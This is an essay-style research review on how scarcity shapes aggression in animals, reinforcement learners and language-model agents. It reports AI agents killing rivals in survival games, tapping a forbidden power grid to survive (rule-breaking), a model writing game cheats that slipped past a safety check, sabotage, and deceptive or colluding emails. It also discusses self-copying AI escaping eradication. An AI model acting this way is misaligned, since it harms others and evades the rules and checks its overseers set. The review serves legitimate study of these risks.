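Tierra's parasites did well only while hosts were common. Aggression can be self-limiting in a similar way, as the Hawk-Dove game shows. The biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price developed this reasoning in the 1970s to explain why animals so often settle disputes without serious fighting.

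Two competitors meet over a resource worth V. A hawk fights until it wins or gets hurt, and a dove backs down if its opponent attacks. Two hawks each win half the time, and the loser pays a cost C. Two doves share the resource or settle the matter at random. The average payoffs are:

| | Against a hawk | Against a dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | (V − C)/2 | V |
| Dove | 0 | V/2 |

If p is the share of hawks in the population, a hawk earns p(V − C)/2 + (1 − p)V on average, and a dove earns (1 − p)V/2. The hawk's advantage is therefore (V − pC)/2. When p is below V/C, hawks do better than doves and spread. When p is above V/C, hawks meet each other so often that they do worse than doves, so their share falls. The population therefore settles at a hawk share of V/C if V is smaller than C. Otherwise, hawks take over completely.

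With C at 10, raising V from 4 to 8 raises the share of hawks from 40 to 80 percent. A fight requires two hawks, so the share of meetings that become fights rises from 16 to 64 percent. The average payoff falls from 1.2 to 0.8, so everybody ends up worse off even though the resource is worth twice as much.

Scarcity raises V when it makes losing worse. Suppose two agents need the same processor for a job due in an hour. If another processor will be free in a minute, the loser is delayed by only a minute, and V is close to zero. If every other processor is busy until tomorrow, V is the full value of the job. For a job with no deadline, V may stay low even in a severe shortage, because the loser can wait. Scarcity can also lower V by leaving too little of the resource to be useful. Ten minutes of processor time is useless to an agent whose job takes an hour and can't be interrupted.

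The cost of fighting, C, matters just as much. If V stays at 4 and C falls from 10 to 5, the share of hawks also rises to 80 percent. A low C may be the greater danger with AI agents. An injured animal can die, but an operator can restart a crashed program in seconds, so C may be tiny unless somebody imposes a penalty, such as loss of access.

The game leaves out conventions, which can prevent fights altogether. Suppose each competitor defends a resource if it got there first and backs down otherwise, much as software uses locks on files. Nobody fights, and with V at 8 and C at 10, the average payoff is 4 instead of 0.8. A hawk that joins this population would earn 3.5, and it would do worse than the others whenever V is below C.

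### Does selection make AI selfish?

In the Hawk-Dove game, strategies that earn more become more common. Whether AI develops this way is disputed. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that it does, and that the most successful agents will probably have undesirable traits. Natural selection needs only three things: individuals that differ, differences that affect which ones survive and multiply, and offspring that resemble their parents. AI has all three, because companies build different systems, some do better than others, and developers carry successful features over into new ones. Selfish species usually have an advantage over species that are altruistic towards other species, so Hendrycks expects agents that show little regard for humans to last longer.

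*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws on Hendrycks's argument, uses "selfish" for traits that expand AI's influence at people's expense, whether or not the program has selfish motives. One example is an AI that helps people build more intelligent systems that happen to be harder to understand.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's idea of selection pressure is broader because it includes continual learning. On this view, a single agent can acquire bad habits without having offspring. If an agent finishes more work when it grabs quota early, and its training rewards finished work, it can learn to do so.

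In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich reply that AI development is more like breeding dogs. Dogs also meet the three conditions for natural selection, yet many breeds are meek and obedient because people chose which dogs would reproduce. People also choose which AI systems to develop and release. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing with other models in the wild. In their view, Hendrycks defines natural selection broadly enough to include breeding, but draws conclusions that hold only for blind selection, where nobody is choosing.

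Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that domesticated AI could still be dangerous, since people have bred vicious dogs and an army could breed lethal AI. To the objection that a capable AI might hide its selfishness from its breeders, they answer that it would already have to be selfish to do this, so the objection doesn't explain where the selfishness came from. That is a fair answer to a claim about natural selection, but it isn't very reassuring if training can make an AI selfish in some other way, which they do not rule out.

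In *Evolvable AI* (2026), the evolutionary biologists Müller and Szathmáry and the AI researcher Steels similarly distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which humans control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises without them. They think AI is moving towards the ecosystem end. Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* quotes and answers their objections to the comparison with dogs.

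One objection is that nobody controls the whole selection process. Anyone can copy and modify a model whose files are public, and even if its developer selects for docility, platforms may select for engagement or for getting past filters. Boudry answers that selection by many people is still breeding. Thousands of people shaped dogs and crops without a central plan, and their differing tastes produced many breeds. If some people select for harmful traits, the harm comes from those people's intentions.

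Müller and colleagues also object that breeders chose traits like fur colour and the taste of milk, which don't affect whether they can control the animal, whereas developers select AI for intelligence. Boudry points to chess programs, which now play far better than the best humans but are no harder to control. This is weak evidence about agents, because a chess program can only choose moves, while an agent that can run code and spend money has many more ways to get round a restriction.

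The dispute over deception bears more directly on competition. Müller and colleagues say that AI systems already deceive. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, replies that a deployed language model has nothing at stake, because its future spread doesn't depend on whether anyone believes it. This may be true of a model answering a single question, but it is doubtful for agents that operators keep or drop based on results. If a sales agent misleads buyers and closes more deals, its operator may give it more customers and copy its instructions into other agents. Misleading sales talk can spread this way even if the agent doesn't care about making sales or being copied.

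An operator can produce an exploiter without meaning to. Suppose a company runs three sales agents and every month gives more work to the one that gets the most replies. One agent sends ten times as many messages as the others. It gets the most replies, so the company gives it more work. Its messages fill customers' inboxes and crowd out its rivals, even though the company was selecting only for replies.

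By Boudry's definition this is still domestication, and the harm comes from people seeking profit. But the comparison with dogs is reassuring mainly because an aggressive dog often bites its owner or the owner's neighbours, and people then kill it or stop it from breeding. The company loses nothing when strangers waste time on its messages. Breeding restrains a harmful trait only if the breeders notice it and have a reason to remove it. Boudry and Friederich argue that even ruthless market competition need not produce selfish AI. That seems right, but it depends on who bears the harm.

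Both sides agree that self-copying AI outside human control would be dangerous, and Boudry supports a ban on releasing it. Müller and colleagues warn that trying to wipe out such programs would favour the ones best at escaping, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Boudry accepts this but expects a long arms race, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, because parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. Tierra is an exception, since its hyper-parasites eliminated the parasites they lived on. But it was a small world with nowhere to hide, so it is weak evidence about the internet.

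### What usage figures can show

If customers select among models as breeders select among animals, some deployed models should be losing work to others. Usage data is the most obvious place to look for this. OpenRouter, for example, gives developers access to many companies' models through one account and publishes how many tokens each model handles. Switching between models is easy there, so the figures should change quickly when a better or cheaper model comes out.

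A falling share doesn't have to mean that a model is losing work. Suppose a model handles 40 of every 100 tokens, and a year later the total has grown tenfold, roughly as fast as Epoch AI thinks demand is growing. If the model's own use has tripled, it now handles 120 tokens out of 1,000. Its share has dropped from 40 to 12 percent because its rivals took most of the new work. In terms of the Lotka-Volterra equations, its population is growing, and so is the carrying capacity.

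Tokens are also a poor measure of work. A model that writes long chains of reasoning can use ten times as many tokens as a rival on the same task, and so appear to dominate without doing more work. One large customer with a badly designed agent can also inflate a model's token count.

Even a real loss of work can have several causes. A company may retire a model and move its users to the successor, which looks like displacement but leaves the company's position unchanged. A provider that runs short of compute may tighten its rate limits and drive away customers who preferred its model. A price rise can also drive customers away, much as a change in fees can remove a type of trading bot that no rival had beaten. Developers who use a switching service probably switch more readily than a large company with a yearly contract, so models may replace each other more slowly in the wider market than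 these developers' behaviour suggests.

Better evidence would come from tracking the same customers and the same kinds of task over time. If many customers moved their bug fixing from one model to another soon after the new model came out, while the old model's price and limits stayed the same, the new model probably displaced the old one for that task. If those customers kept using the old model for translation, it has lost part of its niche and become more specialised. If they stopped using it altogether, it has lost its whole niche with them.

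Even this would miss cases like Sora, which OpenAI closed partly to free compute. Usage figures would show video requests falling to zero and coding requests rising, but the only evidence that the two are connected is OpenAI's own account of its decision.

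## When do reinforcement learners attack rivals over scarce resources?

In Core War, a program could raise its score only by outlasting its rivals, so the game couldn't show how scarcity affects aggression. A better test gives agents something useful to do besides fighting and varies how much there is to share. Researchers usually run such tests with reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for some of them, and gradually adjusts its policy (the rule it uses to choose actions) to get more reward. Nobody tells the program which actions are good, so if it starts attacking rivals, that's probably because attacking has led to more reward.

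In the best-known test, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind had two learners collect apples in a small grid world, where each could fire a beam that temporarily knocked the other out of the game. The learners became more aggressive when apples were scarce (*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, 2017).

### Greed and fear

In the simplest social dilemmas, two players each choose once whether to cooperate or defect. R is the payoff to each if both cooperate, and P is the payoff to each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets T (for temptation) and the cooperator gets S (for sucker). The game is a social dilemma if four conditions hold:

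1. R > P, so both do better by cooperating than by defecting.
2. R > S, so cooperating with a cooperator beats cooperating with a defector.
3. 2R > T + S, so steady cooperation beats taking turns at exploiting each other.
4. T > R (greed), P > S (fear), or both.

A greedy player defects to take advantage of a cooperator. A fearful player defects to avoid being the only cooperator. Three classic games combine these motives differently:

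| Game | R | S | T | P | Motive for defecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 | Greed |
| Stag Hunt | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 | Fear |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 | Both |

Real competitors rarely make a single choice. A fishing crew overfishes across hundreds of trips, and no single trip counts as defecting. Leibo and colleagues therefore label whole policies as cooperative or defecting. They start with a game of many steps, a set of cooperative policies and a separate set of defecting policies. To get the four payoffs, they let policies from the two sets play each other in every combination and average the long-term rewards. The game and the two sets form a sequential social dilemma if the payoffs meet the four conditions from at least one starting state.

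The researcher has to choose which policies count as cooperative and which as defecting. In the apple game, a policy that rarely fires might count as cooperative, one that fires often as defecting, and one in between as neither.

### Gathering

In the apple game, called Gathering, each apple was worth one point and grew back a fixed number of steps after a player picked it. Two hits from the beam removed a player from the game for a fixed number of steps. Neither player gained or lost points from a hit, so firing could help the shooter only by leaving it more apples.

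Leibo and colleagues varied the regrowth time and the removal time. They trained the players for 40 million steps, in rounds of 1,000, and measured how often the players fired while both were in the game. Each player learned separately, using a small neural network with two 32-unit layers, and treated the other player as part of its surroundings.

Players became highly aggressive when apples grew back slowly or when a hit removed the victim for a long time, and were less aggressive when apples were plentiful or removals were short. These differences appeared early in training and mostly lasted. When the firing rate changed with further training, it almost always rose.

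Leibo and colleagues call the removal time the "conflict cost", but the second result is the opposite of what happens in the Hawk-Dove game, where a higher cost of fighting means fewer fights. A Hawk-Dove attacker risks bearing the cost itself, whereas a Gathering player that hits first imposes the whole cost on its rival and has the apples to itself while the rival is gone.

When Leibo and colleagues matched peaceful policies against aggressive ones, most of the social dilemmas they found were Prisoner's Dilemmas. Greed came from the chance to remove the rival and take every apple. Fear came from the risk of never firing against an aggressive rival, because a peaceful player in that position never gets time alone with the apples. Two aggressive players tend to take turns removing each other, so each gets some time alone with them.

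### Why larger networks were more aggressive in one game and less in another

The second game, Wolfpack, rewards teamwork. Two wolves chase a prey animal, and when one touches it, every wolf within a certain distance gets a reward, which is larger if both are close. The wolves hunted together more often when the team bonus was higher or the capture distance was wider. Some found each other first and then hunted, while others found the prey and waited for their partner.

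Leibo and colleagues then changed the learners and found that larger networks made players more aggressive in Gathering but more cooperative in Wolfpack, probably because a larger network can learn the harder behaviour in each game. Attacking is harder in Gathering because a player must track its rival to hit it, but can pick apples while almost ignoring it. In Wolfpack, hunting together is harder than hunting alone because it takes coordination.

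The result means that agents too simple to carry out an attack may look peaceful, not that more capable agents are generally more aggressive. The difficulty of attacking restrains current language models much less, since they can write a program that aims the beam.

Learners also defected more in both games when they valued the future more. Reinforcement learners usually multiply each future reward by a discount factor for every step they have to wait for it. At a factor of 0.99, the default in these experiments, a reward 25 steps away counts for 78 percent of an immediate one. At 0.9 it counts for only 7 percent. In Gathering, a player spends time on an attack now and collects the extra apples later, so a learner that values later rewards more has more reason to attack. When apples were very plentiful, even learners that valued the future highly did not become aggressive.

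Training on a larger store of past experience instead reduced defection in both games. In Gathering, players with more experience of their rival got better at dodging, which helped them more than the extra practice at aiming did.

### When does an attack pay?

A simple calculation helps explain these results. Suppose two agents share a supply of s apples per step and each can pick at most m per step. While both are present, each gets m or half the supply, whichever is smaller. An agent that has removed its rival gets m or the whole supply, whichever is smaller. Its gain per step is therefore:

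min(m, s) − min(m, s/2)

If the supply s is below m, the gain is half of s. The gain peaks when s equals m and falls to zero at 2m, where there is enough for both agents to pick at full speed.

Now let m be 1. Suppose each removal lasts 25 steps, the attacker loses 5 steps of its normal harvest while it chases and aims, and each attack also carries a fixed penalty of 3 apples, which could represent the risk of injury.

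| Supply per step | Gain per step from removal | Net gain with fixed cost | Net gain without fixed cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.1 | −1 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 2 | 5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 7 | 10 |
| 1.8 | 0.1 | −5 | −2 |

At a supply of 1, for instance, the attacker gains 12.5 apples over the 25 steps, but loses 2.5 while aiming and 3 to the fixed penalty for attacking, for a net gain of 7. With this penalty, attacking is worthwhile only if the supply is between 0.3 and about 1.47. Below that range there are too few apples to gain, and above it the rival hardly interferes.

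Gathering has no fixed penalty for attacking, so attacking gets an agent more apples at any supply below about 1.67, however small. As the supply shrinks, the attacker gains fewer apples but also loses less of its harvest while aiming. At any supply up to 1, an attacker ends up with two-thirds more apples over the 30 steps than if it had not attacked. This fits the high aggression that Leibo and colleagues found when apples were scarce.

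The length of time a rival is removed also matters. Without a fixed penalty for attacking, an attack under scarcity benefits the attacker if it removes the rival for longer than the 5 steps the attack takes here. This calculation leaves out retaliation, which would make it less attractive to attack a rival that shoots back. But a peaceful agent facing an aggressive one would still have reason to start shooting.

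### Economic defendability

Ecologists reached a similar conclusion about animals. In *The Evolution of Diversity in Avian Territorial Systems* (1964), the ornithologist Jerram Brown argued that birds should defend something only if it is scarce and "economically defendable", meaning that the benefits of defending it outweigh the time and energy used, the opportunities lost and the risk of injury.

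Brandt's cormorants feed at sea, where they can't keep rivals away from the fish, so they defend only the nest and a few feet around it, however short food gets. Sage grouse could guard food for their young, but there is usually plenty, so guarding it would waste time and energy.

*Integrating resource defence theory with a neural nonapeptide pathway* (Oldfield, Harris and Hofmann, 2015) describes the expected pattern as an upside-down U. Aggression starts when there is enough of a resource to be worth defending and stops when there is so much that defence gains nothing. The table's fixed-cost column shows this pattern.

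The evidence from animals is mixed. *Threshold model of feeding territoriality* (Carpenter and MacMillen, 1975) compared the nectar available to Hawaiian honeycreepers with the birds' energy needs. The results supported a cost-benefit model of when the birds should hold territories, and nectar production mattered more than the number of intruders. But in *Resource defense and monopolization in a marked population of ruby-throated hummingbirds* (Rousseu, Charette and Bélisle, 2014), putting richer nectar in some of the 45 feeders did not change the birds' apparent ability to defend a feeder, and they had less exclusive use of the richer ones.

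Hunger doesn't always increase aggression either. In *Aggressive behaviours, food deprivation and the foraging gene*, fruit flies that had gone 24 hours without food made fewer threats and fenced less with their rivals. One explanation is that hunger makes food more valuable but also makes fighting harder on the flies.

Software agents may lose almost nothing by fighting unless somebody imposes a penalty, as noted for the Hawk-Dove game. Without a penalty, the Gathering results are a better guide to their behavior than the findings on birds, and severe scarcity does not prevent attacks.

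### Learners that hold territory

In Gathering, apples grew back no matter how the players behaved. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) describes a game in which regrowth depended on the apples left nearby. An empty spot with more than four apples close by had a 10 percent chance of growing a new one at each step. With one or two nearby, the chance was 1 percent. With none it was zero, so a patch that lost its last apple stayed bare until the round ended. One hit from the beam removed an agent for 25 steps and, as in Gathering, earned the attacker no points.

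An agent alone on a map learned to harvest apples without destroying its supply. A group of agents went through three phases. In the first, which lasted about 900 rounds, they got better at finding apples and stopped using the beam, which brought them no benefit. In the second, they became so good at harvesting that they stripped the map partway through each round. At the worst point, they collected less than half as many apples as at the start, when they moved at random.

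After about 1,500 rounds, the agents learned that removing a rival when apples were very scarce left more for themselves. They gradually learned to attack when apples were less scarce too, and the total harvest recovered to slightly above its original level. Each hit from the beam removed an agent from the game for up to 25 steps, so fewer agents harvested at once and the apples had time to grow back. In a version without the beam, the agents harvested much less sustainably.

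It is surprising that attacks were worthwhile in such a large group, because the attacker has to share the benefit with everyone who remains. If n agents in the earlier calculation share a scarce supply s equally and there is no fixed cost, removing one rival raises the attacker's share from s/n to s/(n − 1). An attack that takes 5 steps is then worthwhile only if the removal lasts more than 5(n − 1) steps. With twelve agents, that is 55 steps, but removals actually lasted 25.

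But the apples grew in separate patches, so an agent defending the last few in one patch may have only one or two rivals nearby. Removing a rival for 25 steps is worthwhile when up to five agents share a patch. The calculation also assumes a fixed supply, whereas in this game a patch grows back faster when fewer agents harvest it.

Perolat and colleagues let only one of twelve agents use the beam, to see whether agents would learn to keep others out of an area. The armed agent took over a small territory, drove the others away and harvested there without exhausting the apples. It collected more than the unarmed agents, which mostly stripped the rest of the map. The armed agent had a reason to leave apples growing because nobody else could take them.

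When all the agents had beams, the map determined how unequal they became. If the regions were walled and had a single entrance each, the first agent to learn to guard a region could take most of the apples for a long time. Its lead eventually faded if the regions were equally rich, but if one region was richer, the others never caught up. With extra entrances or no walls, learning to guard first gave no such advantage. *Pathways to social inequality* describes a similar theory about early human societies, in which dense, predictable food sources were easier to defend and so helped inequality emerge.

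The recovery doesn't make aggression a good way to manage a shared resource. Late in training, an agent did better by using the beam whatever the others did, so the stable outcome was for everyone to use it. But average harvests were highest when seven agents did not use it. Some removals helped the group by reducing the number of harvesters, but a rule that made agents take turns could have done the same without the time lost to chasing and aiming.

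### Later work in the same games

These 2017 learners were tiny by current standards and couldn't negotiate or make promises. Later experiments changed what agents could learn about each other or what they were rewarded for. In *Towards Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas* (2018), Wang, Hao and colleagues trained a network to estimate how cooperative a player was from its movements. Their agent responded by playing slightly more cooperatively than its opponent. In a version of Gathering, two such agents cooperated with each other, and a single one could avoid exploitation by a selfish opponent. *In Trust We Survive* (2026) reports that a trust mechanism reduced average clashes over 30 runs of a grid harvesting game, even though each agent was rewarded only for what it collected.

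Changing the rewards had a large effect in Guo, Shi and colleagues' *SocialJax* (2025), a set of games that includes three versions of the regrowing-apple game. When each agent was rewarded only for its own apples, average returns were 67 on an open map, 71 on a map with two single-entrance rooms, and 69 on a map whose rooms had two entrances each. When agents shared a reward, returns rose to 420, 338 and 342.

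When agents valued another agent's apple a quarter as much as their own, returns rose from 71 to 191 in the single-entrance rooms but only from 67 to 70 on the open map. Competition for apples did severe damage on the open map without any agent having to fire, because a single selfish agent could ruin everyone's harvest by taking the last apple in each patch.

It is less clear why the selfish agents in SocialJax did so badly in rooms they could have defended, when Perolat and colleagues' learners eventually recovered. One possible reason is that all the agents in the main SocialJax runs used the same network, while Perolat and colleagues' agents each learned separately, so one could discover how to guard a room before the others did.

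Language models that play such games directly still over-harvest. In Guo, Fang and colleagues' *OpenSocialJax* (2026), every team of five, including teams of Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol, eventually used up the apples.

Language models can also write the players' policies as computer code. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Gallego (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to do this for a Gathering map with ten agents and about 120 apple spots. All ten agents ran the same program, and the model revised it three times to raise the average reward. Between revisions, the model received either that average alone or the average plus scores for efficiency, equality, sustainability and peace.

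In Gallego's examples, a program written with only the average reward gave each agent a strip of the map but also included combat rules. Agents fired whenever they had a finishing shot lined up, chased wounded opponents within eight squares, and fled when one hit from removal. Another program, written with the extra scores, assigned each agent the squares it could reach first, updated the boundaries as agents moved, and never had them fire.

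The combat rules couldn't have helped, because only the average score of the ten identical agents counted and apples grew back on a fixed timer. The instructions may have encouraged fighting by describing the beam as a way to remove "rivals" and supplying ready-made functions with names such as "get_opponents" and "exploitative_action". If so, a language model may write aggressive code because a situation resembles a contest, even when attacking gains nothing. A reinforcement learner would first have had to find some benefit in attacking.

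The extra scores made little difference to the total harvest. Gemini's programs collected 4.58 apples per step without them and 4.59 with them, close to the maximum of about 4.8 that 120 spots can produce if each regrows every 25 steps. Claude's programs averaged 3.47 without them and 3.53 with them, and a simple reinforcement learner collected 0.77. The peaceful program is therefore better in Gathering mainly because nobody gets shot, which matters more if the agents belong to different owners.

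Gallego also asked Claude Opus 4.6 to look for ways to cheat in Cleanup, a related game in which apples grow only if agents keep a river clean. The model produced five attacks that changed the game's data directly. One method set rivals' removal time to infinity, which keeps them out of the game permanently and requires no chasing or aiming. All five attacks passed the automatic safety check, which blocked file and network access but couldn't distinguish code that read the game's data from code that changed it.

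## Do language-model agents behave worse when resources run short?

Unlike a reinforcement learner, a language model starts with tendencies learned from human writing and from its developer's later training. It may attack because the situation resembles a story about starving castaways, or give away its last food because its training rewarded kindness, whether or not the action benefits it. Scarcity can therefore affect a language model's behavior by changing both the value of each action and the kind of situation the text seems to describe.

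Researchers study this by putting language-model agents in small simulated worlds. In an early example, GovSim (2024), agents shared a resource and often took too much, but they cooperated better when they could talk to each other. Later simulations gave agents more ways to misbehave, such as killing a neighbour or harming bystanders. Not all of these studies isolated the effect of scarcity, which requires changing only the supply while keeping the model and its instructions the same.

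### Attacks in survival games

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, tested eight models in a version of Sugarscape, a classic simulation of foragers on a grid. An agent spent one unit of energy to stay still and two to move, gained 50 from each energy source it reached, and died when its own energy ran out. It could also give energy to a nearby agent, or kill one and take its energy.

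In the harshest test, two agents stood next to each other with 20 units of energy each on a map with no energy sources. Killing the other agent roughly doubled an agent's remaining time but couldn't save it. GPT-4o attacked in 83 percent of trials, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash each attacked in 50 percent. The other five models never attacked, and one of them, Claude 3.5 Haiku, gave energy away in 83 percent of trials.

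All these percentages are multiples of one-sixth, which suggests only six trials per model. A model that attacks in 30 percent of trials would still have about a 12 percent chance of never attacking in six. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 were among the models that never attacked, although Masumori and Ikegami conclude that larger models are more aggressive.

The two-agent test also had no version with plentiful energy. In longer runs with up to 60 agents and energy on the map, GPT-4o shared often and attacked only occasionally. This is consistent with scarcity making GPT-4o more violent, but those runs differed from the two-agent test in many other ways.

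Masumori and Ikegami told agents that they would die without energy and could "attack and kill" other agents for their energy, but did not tell them to survive. When the researchers added one sentence telling the agent that it was a player in a simulation game, GPT-4o's attack rate fell from 83 to 17 percent and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 50 percent to zero, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's stayed at 50 percent.

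Masumori and Ikegami suggest that GPT-4o attacked out of a genuine survival instinct, because it mostly stopped when told the situation was a game. A simpler explanation is that the model plays whatever part the text suggests, perhaps a desperate creature in one version and a good-natured player in the other. The result may also be partly due to chance, since with six trials per version, a gap this large would appear about 8 percent of the time even if calling the situation a game made no difference.

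The added sentence is also the closest these studies come to checking whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. If models generally attack less when they know nothing is real, simulations could understate how much they would attack in real settings. But a model could just as well treat killing as harmless because it is only a game, and three models with six trials each are too few to show which is more common.

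Pasichnyk (2026), in *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents*, varied scarcity more systematically and found fewer attacks when agents needed more food to survive. Sixteen agents, all running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, gathered food on a small grid and consumed a fixed amount every turn to stay alive. An attack injured the victim, and the attacker lost a token. Two runs in which each agent consumed 2 units of food per turn had 76 and 85 attacks. A single run at 5 units had 61 attacks, and a single run at 7 units had 19.

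Most of this drop occurred because nearly all the agents died at a cost of 7, which ended the game after 20 turns instead of 60. Attacks made up about 9 percent of all actions at that cost, compared with roughly 12 percent at a cost of 2. Even in the easiest setting, only three or four of the 16 agents survived, so the experiment didn't show how they behave when resources are plentiful.

Changing the rules seems to have mattered more than changing the price of food. In another run, Pasichnyk kept the price at 2 but let agents reproduce and send messages, and no agent attacked in 40 turns. This is weak evidence because it was a single run on a different map. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's frequent fighting is also surprising, since two related models never attacked in the Sugarscape test. One possible reason is that every agent in this game had scores for strength, speed and charisma, like a character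 in a role-playing game, where players expect to fight.

### Breaking a rule to stay alive

Mohammadi and Yavari (2025), in *Survival at Any Cost?*, tested 11 models, running each one ten times at each of three levels of supply. Each run involved four copies of one model, and each copy needed 12.5 units of power to last 13 turns. The copies could draw on a shared battery or tap a forbidden power grid, which gave 10 units at a time. The researchers told the models that the grid supplied hospitals and homes, and that tapping it was "a major ethical violation".

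At the low level, each agent started with 10 units and the battery held another 10, so all four could survive if each took exactly 2.5. At the medium and high levels, agents started with 15 and 30 units and could survive without taking anything. The table shows the average number of times per run that the four agents together tapped the grid, for seven of the models and for all 11 combined.

| Model | High supply | Medium supply | Low supply |
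|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24.7 | 34.3 | 36.0 |
| o4-mini | 26.6 | 30.8 | 34.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 19.7 | 27.6 | 31.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 70B | 18.0 | 23.2 | 21.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 12.2 | 9.6 | 13.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.9 | 5.9 | 8.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Average of all 11 models | 11.2 | 13.4 | 14.4 |

In *Survival at Any Cost?*, the highest average under abundant resources is 26.6 violations per run, for o4-mini. This is a lot, because the four agents have only 52 turns between them. The introduction mentions up to 36 violations per run "even under abundant resource conditions", but in the results 36.0 is the average for Gemini 2.0 Flash at the low resource level.

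Scarcity increased violations substantially in a few models and hardly at all in most. In a simple breakdown of the 33 averages (11 models at three supply levels), differences between models account for about 96 percent of the variation and supply level accounts for about 1 percent. The remaining 3 percent comes from some models reacting to scarcity more than others.

Actual need explains even less of the behavior. Gemini 2.0 Flash tapped the grid almost as often at the medium level, where it didn't need to, as at the low level. In one log, a Gemini agent with 16 units of power and at most nine turns left called its supply "dangerously low". The agent seems to have responded to a number that looked small without working out how much it needed.

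The instructions may have encouraged this. They set survival as each agent's primary goal and included a warning that every turn spent talking used precious power. A crisis warning also appeared whenever an agent's power fell below 5. An agent that took nothing would get this warning from about halfway through at the low level, only near the end at the medium level, and never at the high level. So even here, the wording of the prompt varied along with the supply.

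Obeying the rule made some agents less likely to survive. Claude 3.5 Haiku almost never tapped the grid, but only 45 percent of its agents survived at the low level, because they failed to divide the battery evenly. Nearly all the models rarely or never shared power with each other.

Mohammadi and Yavari also added two lines to the prompt for two of the models with the most violations. The lines told the agent that it feels guilty after tapping the grid, and feels connected to the group after giving or receiving power. At the low level, Gemini 2.0 Flash's violations fell from 36.0 to 8.5. That drop of 27.5 is much larger than the 11.3 difference between its high and low levels under the original prompt.

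With the two lines, Qwen 2.5 72B's violations, by contrast, fell from 19.7 to 1.8 at the high resource level but only from 31.3 to 20.8 at the low level. Scarcity increased violations more than tenfold with the new prompt, a far larger effect than without it. Some agents planned to tap the grid first and make up for it later. Testing the two lines only when resources were plentiful would have suggested that they nearly eliminated violations.

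The timing of the text also mattered. In a version where the agent received a message about feeling guilty only after it had tapped the grid, Qwen's violations at the low level fell to 6.9. They fell further, to 3.9, when the agent also kept a written memory of its earlier guilt.

### Fewer jobs, and agents told to be selfish

*The Energy Society* (Hansen, Tonini and colleagues, 2026) limited how much agents could think. Five small models earned energy by answering exam questions, called jobs, and used energy for every token they produced, with larger models using more per token. An agent that ran out switched off until another agent donated energy to it. Each round offered 12 jobs in the standard version and 6 in the scarce one, and agents that solved the same job split the reward.

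When each agent's goal was to maximise its own energy, the three smallest models lasted all 30 rounds in every run, whether there were 12 jobs or 6. Halving the jobs reduced one larger model's average from 14.0 rounds to 9.2 but raised the other's from 5.2 to 7.2. These changes may be noise, because each version was run only five times and results varied widely between runs. With 6 jobs, agents picked the same job 17.2 times per run, up from 12.8 with 12 jobs.

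Halving the number of jobs from 12 to six created only mild scarcity, because each of the five agents could still have one. The shortage was mainly of the best-paid jobs, since the number of hard jobs fell from four to two. Halving the jobs caused fewer clashes than preventing the agents from discussing their plans, which led to 21.0 clashes per run even with all 12 jobs available.

Changing one sentence of the goal had a larger effect on donations. Agents told to maximise their own energy never donated any in the standard version. When Hansen and colleagues told them to maximise the group's total instead, one model used 29 percent of its actions to donate energy, and it ran out of energy in two of the five runs.

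A separate version of the experiment let an agent spend 10 energy to make a job worthless to everyone. Only one model did this, four times in total, and only when agents were competing. Sabotage used up the agent's turn and earned it nothing, so agents had little reason to choose it. Hansen and colleagues did not combine the sabotage option with the shortage of jobs, so the experiment can't show whether scarcity would have made agents more likely to use it.

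In Zhou, Tang and colleagues' *Why Are We Moral?* (2025), the prompt determined which agents were selfish. GPT-5-mini played hunter-gatherers, each instructed to be selfish, devoted to its family, helpful to those who helped in return, or helpful to everyone. All of them also valued survival and reproduction. Each run started with two agents of each type, and all agents knew each other's types in both the standard and the scarce setting.

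When food was scarce, selfish agents sometimes killed other selfish agents. They reasoned that another selfish agent would never help or share, which made it a deadly competitor. Agents devoted to their families also attacked selfish ones pre-emptively, while agents helpful to everyone did not see others as threats in this way. The killings were rare, and the scarce setting had only four runs. Selfish agents survived to the end in one of those four runs and in two of the eight with plentiful food, so there is no sign that killing each other helped them.

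These agents were selfish because their instructions made them so, not because resources were scarce. At most, scarcity determined how far they would go and whom they attacked. It also made other agents more careful about whom they worked with. Agents that helped only those who helped back survived in three of the four scarce runs, compared with two of the eight standard runs.

### A year of running vending machines

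Companies will probably ask agents to buy and sell more often than to forage for survival. In *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026) examined 2,583 emails between agents in Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation of competing vending-machine businesses. Each run usually had four agents trading at the same location for a simulated year. Each agent started with $500, paid $2 a day, ordered its own stock and set its own prices, and could trade with its rivals. The 20 runs included 13 models.

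The agents were instructed to run their businesses profitably, with no instruction for or against honesty. This avoids the main problem with the survival games, where the text practically encourages desperate behaviour.

Li and colleagues used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to judge each email and ordinary code to check factual claims against the simulation's records. They counted an email as misaligned if it contained a false factual claim, manipulation, a threat or an attempt to collude, such as a proposal to fix prices. By this measure, 12.6 percent of the emails were misaligned, and about two-thirds of those contained false claims.

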